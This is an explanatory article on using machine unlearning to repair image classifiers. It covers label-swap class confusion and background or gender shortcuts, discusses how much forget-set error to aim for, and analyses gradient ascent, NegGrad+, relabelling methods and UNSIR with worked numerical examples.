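# Correcting bias and class confusion in deep classifiers by unlearning

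## Machine unlearning and the faults it is used to repair

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer influence its behaviour. Researchers first wanted it mainly for privacy, so that when a person withdraws their data, the model loses whatever it gained from that data. The same methods can also be used to repair models. When a model makes bad predictions because part of its training data was bad, removing the influence of that part might correct the predictions with far less computation than training a new model.

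Much of the repair work concerns image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Some classifiers confuse two classes because some of their training images were mislabeled. Others rely on a cue that is only correlated with the right answer, such as the background of a photo, or on a protected attribute such as gender. Many unlearning methods work by raising the model's error on the unwanted examples, but a model can get worse on a set of images in many ways, and only some of them fix the original fault.

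### How a classifier learns from labels

A deep classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called weights. For each photo, it produces one score per class. The final layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extracted, plus a constant for that class. This constant is called the bias term and is unrelated to bias in the sense of unfairness.

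A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Say a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and frogs gives a photo of a cat the scores 2.0, 0.7 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.01 and 1.11, which add up to 10.51. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.703 for cat, 0.192 for dog and 0.105 for frog, so the network predicts cat.

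Training a classifier usually involves measuring its error with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. The formula uses whatever label the photo carries, whether or not it is correct, so the loss is 0.35 if the label is "cat" and 1.65 if it is "dog".

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats this over many batches of examples. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* derives, the slope with respect to each class's score is the predicted probability, minus 1 if that class is the label. For the cat photo labelled "cat", the slopes are −0.297, 0.192 and 0.105, so a training step raises the cat score and lowers the other two. With the label "dog",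 they become 0.703, −0.808 and 0.105, so the step lowers the cat score and raises the dog score. This push is more than twice as strong, since a wrong label has the largest effect when the model had the right answer.

### Forget sets and retain sets

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, call the trained classifier before any unlearning the original model. They split its training data into a forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the remaining examples. The obvious way to remove the forget set's influence is retraining, which means training a new network on the retain set alone. This network cannot carry any trace of the forget set, so retraining is the usual reference for successful unlearning. However, retraining is slow and must be repeated for every new request.

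In class unlearning, the forget set is every training example of one class. In selective unlearning, it is only some examples of a class, and the model should normally still recognise that class from the remaining examples. The selective forget set can be much smaller. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Kurmanji and colleagues remove either all the training images of one class (a tenth of the data) or 100 of them (0.25 per cent).

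The forget error is the share of forget-set examples on which the model does not predict their training label, even if that label was wrong. Suppose the forget set contains a photo of a cat labelled "dog". A repaired model that predicts "cat" raises the forget error, which is the desired result here, but a damaged model that predicts "frog" raises it by the same amount.

### From deleting data to repairing models

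The term "machine unlearning" dates from Cao and Yang's 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, which puts privacy first among the reasons for unlearning. Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014 under a "right to be forgotten" ruling by the European Union's highest court. But deleting a record does not change the models that companies have already trained on it.

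Cao and Yang also proposed unlearning as a way to repair systems, so it is only roughly true that this use came later. They wanted security systems to recover from training data that attackers had polluted, and recommendation systems to recover from mistakes. For example, a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Google then kept sending the lab member news about the show, even after he deleted the search record.

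Their technique suited models simpler than deep networks. It recasts a learning algorithm so that the model depends on the training data only through a small number of sums. To forget an example, one subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. A deep network has no such sums. Each training step starts from the weights left by all the earlier steps, so the effect of one image mixes with the effects of the others, and nobody has an exact way to subtract it that takes little computation.

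Methods for deep networks are therefore approximate, and researchers long judged them mostly by how closely they matched retraining. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, shifted the focus towards repair. They pointed out that small amounts of corrupted data can harm a model's behaviour well beyond the corrupted examples, and that unlearning could undo the harm as people discover the bad data. More recently, *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes controllable forgetting to make vision models fairer, and *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (2026) reports what it calls the first investigation of how unlearning algorithms behave on biased data.

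### Cats labelled as dogs

Class confusion is a model's tendency to mistake members of one class for members of another. Goel and colleagues produce it deliberately by swapping labels between equal numbers of training images from two classes and leaving the rest of the data unchanged. They train a classifier on this data, then use an unlearning method to remove the influence of the mislabeled images. In CIFAR-10 they use cats and dogs, which look alike.

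The swapped labels cause two kinds of error, which Goel and colleagues measure separately. The network memorises the bad examples, so it predicts "dog" for the particular cats that carried that label. It also makes the same mistake on cats outside the training set, which they call property generalisation. Users of the classifier will care mostly about this second kind of error.

A few wrong labels can change how a network classifies images it has never processed. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) isolates this effect by sorting CIFAR-10 into two labels, animals and objects, and flipping the label of each training cat to "object" with a probability of 30 per cent. This makes about 3 per cent of all the labels wrong. The trained network misclassifies roughly 30 per cent of unseen cats as objects, while other animals are largely unaffected, even though no training label separated cats from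 other animals.

Part of the explanation lies in what a single training step does. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, studied how a step on one image *x* changes the network's output *f* on another image *x′*. For a small step, the change is approximately

*f*(*x′*, *w*⁺) − *f*(*x′*, *w*) ≈ −η · (∂*L*/∂*f*) · ⟨∇*f*(*x′*), ∇*f*(*x*)⟩

Here *w* and *w*⁺ are the weights before and after the step, η is the step size, and ∂*L*/∂*f* is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on *x*. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which multiplies the output's slopes on the two images, weight by weight, and adds up the products. The sum is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. In a simple two-layer network, that tends to happen when the two images activate many of the same units.

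He and Su call a classifier locally elastic if a training step on one input changes its predictions a lot for similar inputs and little for dissimilar ones. In their illustration, training on an image of an Egyptian cat should change the prediction for a Persian cat, while training on a German shepherd should hardly change the prediction for a trailer truck. They tested this on two synthetic data sets by measuring the correlation between the distance between two points and the size of the effect that a step on one had on the other. The correlation was −0.97 and −0.92 in ordinary networks, compared with −0.48 and −0.14 in purely linear networks of the same size.

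So a training step on a cat labelled "dog" also raises the dog score of similar cats, whether or not they are in the training set. Steps on correctly labelled cats lower that score, and most new cats are still classified correctly. But a network that trains until it fits every label probably ends up predicting "dog" in small regions around the mislabelled cats, and it misclassifies any new cat that falls in one of them. He and Su liken local elasticity to nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Under that rule, if 30 per cent of the training cats were mislabelled, about 30 per cent of new cats would be misclassified, which matches the experiment's result. This explanation is heuristic, because an approximation for one small step does not prove anything about a whole training run.

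The same formula applies to unlearning. A step that raises the error on one cat image also changes the predictions for its neighbours, including those in the retain set.

### Birds and their backgrounds

A classifier can also go wrong when every label is correct. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. If the cows in the training photos nearly always stand on grass, a classifier can find cows by detecting grass, but this fails for a cow on a beach. The feature itself, here the grass, is also commonly called a shortcut. In a real case the paper describes, a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia, it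 made reasonably good predictions despite having learned little about pneumonia itself.

Ordinary testing misses such faults. Developers usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so the cows in the test set also stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues stress that such a test cannot show whether a classifier has learned the shortcut or the intended rule.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds to study the problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

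An example is bias-aligned if the shortcut points to the right label, as with a gull over the ocean, and bias-conflicting if it points to the wrong one, as with a gull in a forest. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on this data in the ordinary way, its test accuracy was 97.3 per cent on average but 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average is high because it weights each combination by its share of the training data, where bias-conflicting examples are rare. The network classified every training image correctly, so it seems to have memorised the exceptions and relied on the background for new birds.

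A protected attribute can mislead a classifier in the same way as the background. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the class and gender as the misleading cue. Blond men appear in 1,387 of its 162,770 training images.

The mislabelled cat and dog images form a natural forget set because each swapped label is wrong on its own. Choosing a forget set for Waterbirds is harder. No single image is wrong, and the problem comes from how often each type of bird appears with each background, so any choice of which images to forget needs to be justified.

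### What counts as success

Kurmanji and colleagues argue that forgetting has no single definition, because what to measure depends on the purpose of forgetting. They distinguish three purposes: removing biases, resolving confusion and protecting privacy.

For removing biases, success means the highest possible forget error. "Bias" is meant broadly here, since the forget set holds examples whose labels represent any behaviour that is no longer wanted, whether biased, outdated or incorrect. The model should never predict those labels again. In the experiments for this purpose, the forget set is a class, or part of one, from an ordinary image collection, with no misleading background added. These experiments can show that a method raises the error on the forget set, but not whether it could stop a bird classifier from relying on water in the background.

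For resolving confusion, the forget set consists of all the mislabelled examples. Kurmanji and colleagues measure success on other images, using the retain set and unseen test images. They count how often the model mistakes one of the two classes for the other, and they also count all mistakes on members of the two classes, whichever class the model predicts. Both counts should be low. The broader count is a useful safeguard because a model could stop misclassifying cats as dogs but start misclassifying them as frogs.

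When unlearning is used for privacy, the forget error should be only as high as retraining would make it, because unusually poor performance on particular images can expose them to a membership inference attack, an attempt to work out which examples a model was trained on.

Whatever the purpose of unlearning, Kurmanji and colleagues also require the unlearned model to stay accurate on the retain set and on new data, and they want the procedure to be efficient enough to be worth using instead of retraining.

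## Choosing what to forget and how much error to aim for

Repairing a model by unlearning starts with choosing which training examples go into the forget set and what the model should predict for them afterwards. To remove biases, Kurmanji and colleagues aim for the highest possible error on the forget set. That goal suits some forget sets but would ruin the model if applied to others.

### Three kinds of forget set

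Some forget sets contain examples with wrong labels, such as a cat labelled "dog". After the repair, the model should predict "cat", which counts as an error against the training label, so the forget error should be close to 100 per cent.

Other forget sets contain correctly labelled examples with a shortcut, such as a gull over the ocean labelled "waterbird". After a good repair, the model should still predict "waterbird", but because of the bird rather than the ocean, so the error on the forget set should stay low.

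A forget set can also be a whole class, for instance a product category that a shop no longer sells. The model should never predict this class again, so the right forget error is 100 per cent. Images of that class then have no correct label, unless the system can answer "none of these". Class unlearning is a poor way to remove a shortcut in Waterbirds, which has only two classes, because the network would then give every bird the same label.

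### What retraining does to each of them

Kurmanji and colleagues report the forget error of retrained ResNets, a common design for image networks. CIFAR-5 is a subset of CIFAR-10 with five classes and 100 training images per class. Lacuna-10 contains photos of ten celebrities, with one class for each person.

| Forget set | Data | Forget error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mislabelled images, 50 from each of two classes | CIFAR-5 | 90.33% |
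| 4,000 mislabelled images, 2,000 from each of two classes | CIFAR-10 | 98.57% |
| 100 correctly labelled images of one class | CIFAR-10 | 29.67% |
| 100 correctly labelled photos of one person | Lacuna-10 | 1.0% |
| Every training image of one class | CIFAR-10 | 100% |

When the forget set contains wrong labels, aiming for maximal error is nearly the same as aiming to match a retrained network. On CIFAR-5, the retrained network still predicts the wrong label for 9.67 per cent of the forget set, although it never trained on those labels. It also confuses the two classes on about 18 of their 200 unseen test images (9.2 per cent), so its errors on the forget set look like ordinary mistakes between similar images. On CIFAR-10, the two rates are 1.43 and 1.6 per cent. A model that reached 100 per cent error on the wrong labels would be avoiding mistakes that the retrained network makes.

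However, a forget error of 90 per cent includes predictions of a third class, so fewer than 90 per cent of the predictions are right. The retrained CIFAR-5 network misclassifies 24 per cent of unseen images from the two classes, mostly as a third class. If it treats the forgotten images the same way, it classifies about 76 per cent of them correctly and about 15 per cent as a third class.

When a whole class is to be forgotten, the two targets agree almost automatically, because no training step raises the class's score once it has been removed from the training data. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports this for ten classes in turn. The original model recognised between 89.0 and 97.9 per cent of each class's images, and the retrained models recognised none. Zero accuracy is weak evidence of forgetting, though, since a network can stop predicting a class while keeping most of what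 it learned about it.

The targets differ for the 100 correctly labelled images. The retrained network can still recognise about 70 of them because thousands of other images of the same class remain in the retain set. On the celebrity photos, it recognises 99 of the 100. Maximal error would require the model to misclassify all 100.

### When the images carry a shortcut

Those 100 images are ordinary photos with no added cue. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* reports widely varying forget errors for forget sets that do have one. In a smile detector trained on CelebA, where smiling women outnumber smiling men by about six to one, retraining without the biased group gives a forget error of 12.73 per cent. The error is 82.33 per cent for photos of birds taken from a distance and 85.9 per cent for CIFAR-10 birds with a red patch in the corner.

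The high figures do not show that high error is desirable. The labels in these forget sets are correct, so errors on them are real mistakes. The network retrained without distant birds misclassifies four in five of them, compared with one in five for the original model. Test accuracy also falls, from 78.69 to 63.03 per cent. Distant photos often belong to particular species, so leaving them out probably removes much of those species' training data. The red patch result is harder to explain, because the half of the training birds without a patch stayed in the retain set.

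Retraining is therefore a doubtful target when the forget set contains correctly labelled images that the model needs. This problem would be severe in Waterbirds, where forgetting every waterbird on water would leave only 56 waterbirds in the retain set.

### Why one percentage is not enough

When the labels are right and the goal is to forget particular examples, the usual target for accuracy on those examples is the accuracy the model would have on images it never trained on. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) states the general aim that performance on the forget set should approximate performance on a held-out test set. Kurmanji and colleagues estimate the target without retraining by measuring the error on held-out images with the same mix of classes as the forget set. The mix matters because some classes are harder than others. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the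 retrained network's forget error was 29.67 per cent, while its error across all ten classes was 17.4 per cent.

The right target also differs between images. *PeriUn* (2026) compares the model's confidence on each forget example before and after retraining. Confidence changed little on examples that the original model classified with high confidence. It shifted more on low-confidence examples, which accounted for most of the misclassifications. An unlearning method could therefore match the retrained model's overall forget error but misclassify different images.

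Memorisation helps to explain the difference. A network has memorised an example if it is much more likely to classify that example correctly after training on it than after training without it. The network can learn to classify a typical cat from other cats, but it may get an unusual one right only because it trained on that image. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that accuracy on the forget set was significantly lower when the set contained more memorised examples.

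Several methods meant to imitate retraining overshoot it. *FaLW* (2026) found that SalUn, one such method, consistently gave forget-set examples lower probabilities than retraining did, even though it also used the retain set to protect the model. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) attributes the overshoot to training the model on deliberately incorrect labels for the forget set. With a large enough learning rate, SalUn and a similar method learned those labels with high confidence, and accuracy on the forget set fell to zero.

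### The case for maximal error

Kurmanji and colleagues' argument for maximal error rests on three premises:

1. The labels in the forget set represent behaviour that nobody wants any more.
2. The model should never repeat unwanted behaviour, so it should never predict those labels for those examples.
3. The forget error measures how often the model avoids predicting them.

If all three are true, the best forget error is 100 per cent.

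The first two premises hold for a cat labelled "dog". They also hold when prejudice has distorted the labels, for example if annotators marked the same expression as "smiling" on women and "not smiling" on men. Such labels are wrong, and a model should not reproduce them.

The first premise fails for the gull over the ocean, because the prediction "waterbird" is correct and only the reliance on the water is unwanted. With only two classes, a network that avoids predicting "waterbird" has to predict "landbird". At 100 per cent forget error, it would misclassify every waterbird on water in the forget set, and probably many similar birds outside it, since a training step on one image also changes the predictions for images like it.

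Suppose the network had learned to use the shape of the bird instead of the background. It would still classify the gull as a waterbird, so its forget error would be close to zero, just like the original model's. Forget error therefore can't show whether the repair worked. Checking that requires testing the network on bias-conflicting images, such as gulls in a forest.

*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* reports a case of near-maximal error on correct labels. Gradient ascent, which updates the weights in the direction that increases the loss, raised the forget error on the CelebA group to 96.61 per cent. The classifier had only two possible answers, so it gave the wrong one almost every time. Its accuracy on test images fell from 94.20 to 50.90 per cent, about the level of random guessing.

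The third premise is true but doesn't specify which class the model predicts instead. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "healing", the accuracy on the corrupted training examples when scored against their correct labels. Healing is the better measure of a repair, but it requires knowing the correct labels. The best practical argument for maximal error is that it requires knowing only that a label is wrong.

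### Finding the examples

The most direct way to find wrong labels is an audit, in which people check the labels by hand, but this is too expensive for a very large data set. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, suggest that developers rigorously check a random sample instead. Checking a tenth of the data would uncover about a tenth of the wrong labels, and the rest would stay in the retain set, where they can undermine the repair. Auditors must be able to recognise the correct class, so they can also record it while checking.

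Developers can find images with a shortcut by using group annotations, which record the misleading attribute for each image. If the training images have these annotations, selecting a group takes one line of code. Other annotations can sometimes be used instead. For example, *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* identifies distant birds by the size of the box that annotators drew around each bird. But both methods select every image with the cue, including harmless ones.

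Influence estimates address this by asking how much each training image helps or hurts the model on other images. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, approximate a network's margin on a validation image *z*, meaning the log odds it gives to the correct class, by a sum over the training images:

margin(*z*) ≈ Σᵢ τᵢ(*z*)

A negative coefficient τᵢ(*z*) means that training on image *i* makes the correct answer on *z* less likely. The method averages the coefficients within each group *g* of validation images, such as waterbirds on land, and combines the averages into one score per training image:

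*A*ᵢ = Σ_g *w*_g τᵢ(*g*), where *w*_g = exp(ℓ_g) / Σ_h exp(ℓ_h)

Here ℓ_g is the original model's loss on group *g*, so groups on which the model does badly get more weight. For example, two groups with losses of 1.2 and 0.2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a training image has an average coefficient of −0.3 on the first group and 0.1 on the second, its score is −0.19. Jain and colleagues remove all images with negative scores and retrain.

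Removing the chosen images and retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.9 to 87.2 per cent. On a version of CelebA where the network classifies people as old or young, removing about 10,000 images raised it from 56.7 to 75.6 per cent, while balancing the groups would have required removing 30,000. These results support the choice of images, but they do not show that unlearning the same images would work, because they come from retraining. The gains also did not depend on raising the error on the removed images.

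Many images in the most harmful subgroups had annotation errors, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey. A list of harmful images can therefore include both mislabeled and correctly labeled images, and someone has to separate them before setting a target error.

The method needs group annotations for a validation set, though not for the much larger training set. It also needs a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues average their coefficients over 100 networks, each trained on half the data, which is roughly equivalent to training 50 networks on all of it. Compared with that, unlearning instead of retraining once saves little computation, unless the estimates can be reused for many repairs.

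Without any group annotations, the problem has no general solution. Jain and colleagues point out that one could always define a group containing only the classifier's mistakes, and its accuracy on that group would be zero. In practice, the groups people care about have some structure. A version of Jain and colleagues' method looks for validation images that depend on unusual training images, treats them as a group, and reaches 81.0 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

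*Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* divides a forget set using a signal that takes less work to obtain. The method changes the weights by a small step of fixed length in the direction that increases the loss on one image, then measures how much that loss rises, a quantity called sharpness. Sharpness tends to be near zero for bias-aligned images and larger for bias-conflicting ones. This requires no annotations, but the division is rough. The best results came from selecting the 5 per cent of images with the highest sharpness from a forget set in which 0.5 per cent were bias-conflicting, so at least nine in ten of the selected images were bias-aligned.

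### Matching the target to the fault

The target error follows from whether the training labels are right, and the fault usually determines that.

| Fault | Forget set | Target forget error | Are correct labels available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model confuses two classes because of swapped labels | The mislabelled images | Close to 100%, with as many predictions as possible going to the correct class | Yes, if auditors recorded them or if it is known which two classes were swapped |
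| Prejudice distorted the labels | The images with distorted labels | Close to 100%, as for other wrong labels | Only if someone labels the images again |
| The model relies on a background or a protected attribute, and the labels are correct | Images that carry the cue, preferably only those that do harm | Low: no higher than on similar held-out images. Accuracy on bias-conflicting images should rise | Yes, the training labels |
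| The model predicts a class that should no longer exist | Every training image of that class | 100% | No, unless the images fit one of the remaining classes |

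## Raising the error by gradient ascent and by learned noise

The simplest way to raise a model's error on a forget set is gradient ascent, which updates the weights to increase the loss on that set. A few steps can correct a wrong prediction, but they can also make a correct one wrong, and the procedure has no natural stopping point.

### One step of ascent

Ascent adds the slope of the loss to each class's score instead of subtracting it. For a label *y*, a step size η and a predicted probability *p*ₖ for each class *k*, the scores *z*ₖ change as follows:

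*z*ₖ ← *z*ₖ + η(*p*ₖ − 1) for the label *y*

*z*ₖ ← *z*ₖ + η*p*ₖ for every other class

Suppose a network has learned the wrong label, "dog", for a photo of a cat. Its scores for the photo are 2 for cat, 4 for dog and −1 for car, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.118, 0.876 and 0.006. With a step size of 1, ascent lowers the dog score by 0.124 and raises the cat score by 0.118 and the car score by 0.006.

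Each of the other classes gains in proportion to the probability it already has, so nearly all of the gain goes to the runner-up, which here is the cat. Repeating the step gives these probabilities:

| Steps | Cat | Dog | Car | Loss for the label "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.118 | 0.876 | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.847 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.536 | 0.455 | 0.010 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 4.69 |
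| 10 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 8.65 |

The prediction changes from "dog" to "cat" at the fifth step. The probability of "car" grows a little at first, then shrinks once "cat" is the most probable class. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, in which a negative step moves probability from unlikely classes to the most likely one. The effect is stronger when the unlearned label is already improbable.

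This calculation treats the scores as directly adjustable. A real update changes the weights, and the network uses the same weights for every image, so the exact changes in the scores depend on the network, and the scores of other images change too.

### Why the same step repairs one label and spoils another

Gradient ascent corrected the cat photo because cat, the true class, had the second-highest score. It is reasonable to expect this when two similar classes have swapped some labels. The retain set still contains many correctly labelled cats, which train the network to give such photos a high cat score. To memorise the wrong label, the network only has to raise the dog score above the cat score.

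If the runner-up is a third class, ascent promotes that class instead. With scores of 4 for dog, 2 for frog and 1 for cat, repeated steps would end in a confident prediction of "frog". *ExPO* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, likewise finds that lowering the probability of bad answers is not effective by itself unless the model already gives the correct ones a high probability.

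The formula is also the same whether the label is right or wrong. If the photo had shown a dog and received the same scores, the network would have called it a cat after five steps. Forget sets usually contain some correct labels, which ascent would turn into new mistakes. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), a comparison of unlearning methods for noisy labels, uses a filter to pick out suspicious training examples, and any such filter is likely to flag some correct labels too.

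According to the approximation that He and Su studied, a step that lowers the dog score of one cat photo tends to lower it for similar photos. This spillover helps correct other cats that the network mistakes for dogs, but it can also wrongly lower the score of real dogs that look like the cat.

### Why ascent starts slowly and then runs away

Networks are often trained until they fit nearly every training image with high confidence, which makes ascent slow to start. *CE-U* (2025) points out that the slope for the label is very small when its probability is close to 1. If the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.999, a unit step would lower the dog score by only 0.001. It would take about 500 such steps for the cat and dog scores to become equal, compared with five in the example above.

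The steps get larger as the prediction gets worse. Once the probability of "dog" is near zero, each unit step lowers the dog score by almost 1 and raises the leading class's score by almost 1. Ordinary training slows down because the slopes shrink towards zero as the predictions improve, but under ascent they approach their largest values. The loss also has no upper limit, because it is the negative logarithm of a probability that approaches zero. In the example, it keeps rising by about 2 per step.

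*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proves that if gradient ascent drives the loss of a plain feedforward network to infinity, the scores go to infinity too. Then either the weights of the final layer grow without limit, or the features that feed into that layer grow without limit and the gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps.

The forget error, however, cannot exceed 100 per cent. For the cat photo, it reaches that maximum at the fifth step, when the prediction changes. Later steps don't raise the error, but they keep changing the weights, which affects other images. Running ascent until the loss is as high as possible therefore does a lot of damage after the last useful step.

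In language models, the collapse can be very quick. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps and the model's output became noise. The paper excludes plain gradient ascent from its comparison of 14 methods because it never converges.

A single ascent step is much easier to justify than many. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, one step can unlearn one training example in both linear classifiers and two-layer networks. The idea is that a memorised example has an unnaturally low loss, and a small ascent step undoes some of the overfitting. The proof does not cover unlearning a forget set of several thousand images, which usually takes many steps that affect one another.

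### Adding the retain set: NegGrad and NegGrad+

NegGrad, short for "negative gradient", repeats gradient ascent on the forget set alone. In *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021) used it to remove four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from All-CNN, a small image network. Accuracy on those four classes fell from 78.00 to 1.44 per cent, but it also fell on the other six, from 87.06 to 22.00 per cent.

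Kurmanji and colleagues proposed a stronger version, NegGrad+, which trains on the retain set in the ordinary way at the same time. It minimises a weighted difference:

*L*(*w*) = β × (mean loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) × (mean loss on the forget set)

They tuned the weight β to get a high forget error without destroying accuracy on the retain set and on validation images. They used a β of 0.95 and ten epochs (passes through the data) in their small experiments, which had 500 training images, and a β of 0.9999 and five epochs in their large ones. They warn that training explodes quickly when β is small.

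Both terms are averages, so the weight of each image depends on the sizes of the two sets as well as on β. In a small experiment with 25 images to forget, a β of 0.95 gives each forget image the same weight as each retained one, with the opposite sign. In the large CIFAR-10 experiments, which have 40,000 training images, a β of 0.9999 gives each forget image about 4 per cent of the weight of a retained one when the forget set holds 100 images, and about 0.1 per cent when it holds a whole class.

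Tang and Khanna (2025), *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, call the two-term loss simply NegGrad. Their rule of thumb also weights every image equally, by setting β to the retain set's share of the training data. They prove that the training loss converges if β is at least that high, for a two-layer network and under further assumptions. The rule would give 0.9975 for 100 CIFAR-10 images and 0.9 for a whole class, so Kurmanji and colleagues' choice was far more cautious.

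Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive why too much weight on forgetting causes trouble. Their exact results are for linear regression, where a model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. Let ρ be the weight of a forget example relative to a retained one, and let *e* be the error that a retrained model makes on the forget example. For a single forget example, the unlearned model's prediction differs from the retrained model's by

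ρ*k* / (1 − ρ*k*) × *e*

Here *k* measures how distinctive the example is compared with the retained data. If *k* is 0.2, a weight of 0.04 pushes the prediction past the retrained model's by less than 1 per cent of *e*, a weight of 1 by a quarter of *e*, and a weight of 4 by four times *e*. At a weight of 5 the denominator is zero and the objective has no minimum. A weight of zero reproduces retraining, and any positive weight overshoots it unless the retrained model already fits the label perfectly.

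The formula does not carry over exactly to deep classifiers, which are nonlinear and use a different loss. But it explains why a method can work well at one setting and diverge at a slightly higher one, and why the limit depends on the forget set. Adding a retain term doesn't guarantee stability in practice. Garg and colleagues found that the weights of language models still grew excessively when they combined ascent with ordinary training on retained text.

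The forget loss is also a poor way to tell whether the unlearning has worked. Zhao and colleagues matched several gradient-based methods to the forget loss of a retrained network on a class of handwritten digits, but the methods still behaved very differently from each other and from the retrained network. An average can hide such differences because the loss on a single image has no upper limit. A mean loss of 2.3 could come from a model that gives every forget image's label a probability of 0.1, or from one that has a loss of 23 on one image in ten and still predicts the unwanted label with certainty on the other nine.

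Kurmanji and colleagues recommend NegGrad+ as a baseline for future work, although their own method, SCRUB, outperformed it.

### Relabelling the forget set

Ascent specifies only which label to avoid. An alternative is to give each forget image a different label and then train on it in the ordinary way. For the cat photo labelled "dog", a unit step changes the scores as follows:

| Update | Cat | Dog | Car |
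|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent on "dog" | +0.118 | −0.124 | +0.006 |
| Training on the new label "cat" | +0.882 | −0.876 | −0.006 |
| Training on the new label "car" | −0.118 | −0.876 | +0.994 |

Relabelling lowers the dog score seven times as much as ascent does, because a new label has a strong effect when the network is confident in the old one. The steps then shrink as the network learns the new label, whereas the steps of ascent grow, and the loss cannot fall below zero. However, the result depends on the new label. Relabelling the photo as "cat" corrects the mistake, but "car" replaces it with a stranger one and also lowers the score of the correct class.

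In 2021, Graves and colleagues proposed choosing the new labels at random. In the version that Tang and Khanna describe, each forget image gets a new random label in every epoch. No fixed prediction can fit labels that keep changing, so the network minimises its loss by giving all the classes similar probabilities. Gradient ascent instead drives it towards confident misclassification.

Boundary Shrink instead assigns each forget image to the nearest class other than its training label, while a variant called Boundary Expand assigns the images to an extra "shadow" class. For a cat mislabelled as "dog", the nearest other class is probably "cat", so Boundary Shrink would correct the label without anyone checking the photo. For a correctly labelled dog, the nearest other class is probably also "cat". Like gradient ascent, the method therefore corrects mislabelled images but introduces errors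 for correctly labelled ones.

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested each method on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The task was to forget 1,000 of the 5,000 images of one class, all correctly labelled. A network retrained without those images still recognised 93.40 per cent of them, but after either boundary method the network recognised fewer than 23 per cent. Even though the other 4,000 images of the class stayed in the retain set, test accuracy fell from 93.24 to below 83 per cent, about as much as if the network had stopped recognising the class altogether.

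When the goal is to remove a whole class, how the methods rank depends on the dataset. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* tests them on three image datasets in which 99.5 per cent of the forget class is bias-aligned. The table shows accuracy on the forget class after unlearning, so lower is better. BAR contains photos of human actions, and Biased NICO++ contains objects in different settings.

| Method | Waterbirds | BAR | Biased NICO++ |
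|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 34.96% | 58.59% | 22.33% |
| Random labels | 18.20% | 24.97% | 28.72% |
| Boundary Shrink | 26.47% | 52.37% | 23.44% |
| Boundary Expand | 20.00% | 30.34% | 29.38% |

NegGrad did worst on two collections and best on the third. One reason it did poorly is that it raised the loss much less on bias-aligned images than on bias-conflicting ones. The differences between the relabelling methods are harder to interpret. Waterbirds has only two classes, so a random wrong class is also the nearest wrong class, and the eight-point gap between the methods presumably comes from the training settings.

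### Learning noise that stands in for a class

All of these methods need the forget images. Tarun and colleagues wanted to unlearn without them. They describe a company that has to remove a person's face from a recognition system but may no longer use that person's photos, even for unlearning. Their method, UNSIR (Unlearning by Selective Impair and Repair), replaces the photos with artificial noise.

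The noise *N* has the same size as an input image and starts out as random values. The method freezes the network's weights and adjusts the pixels of *N* to minimise

−*L*(*f*(*N*), *y*) + λ‖*N*‖

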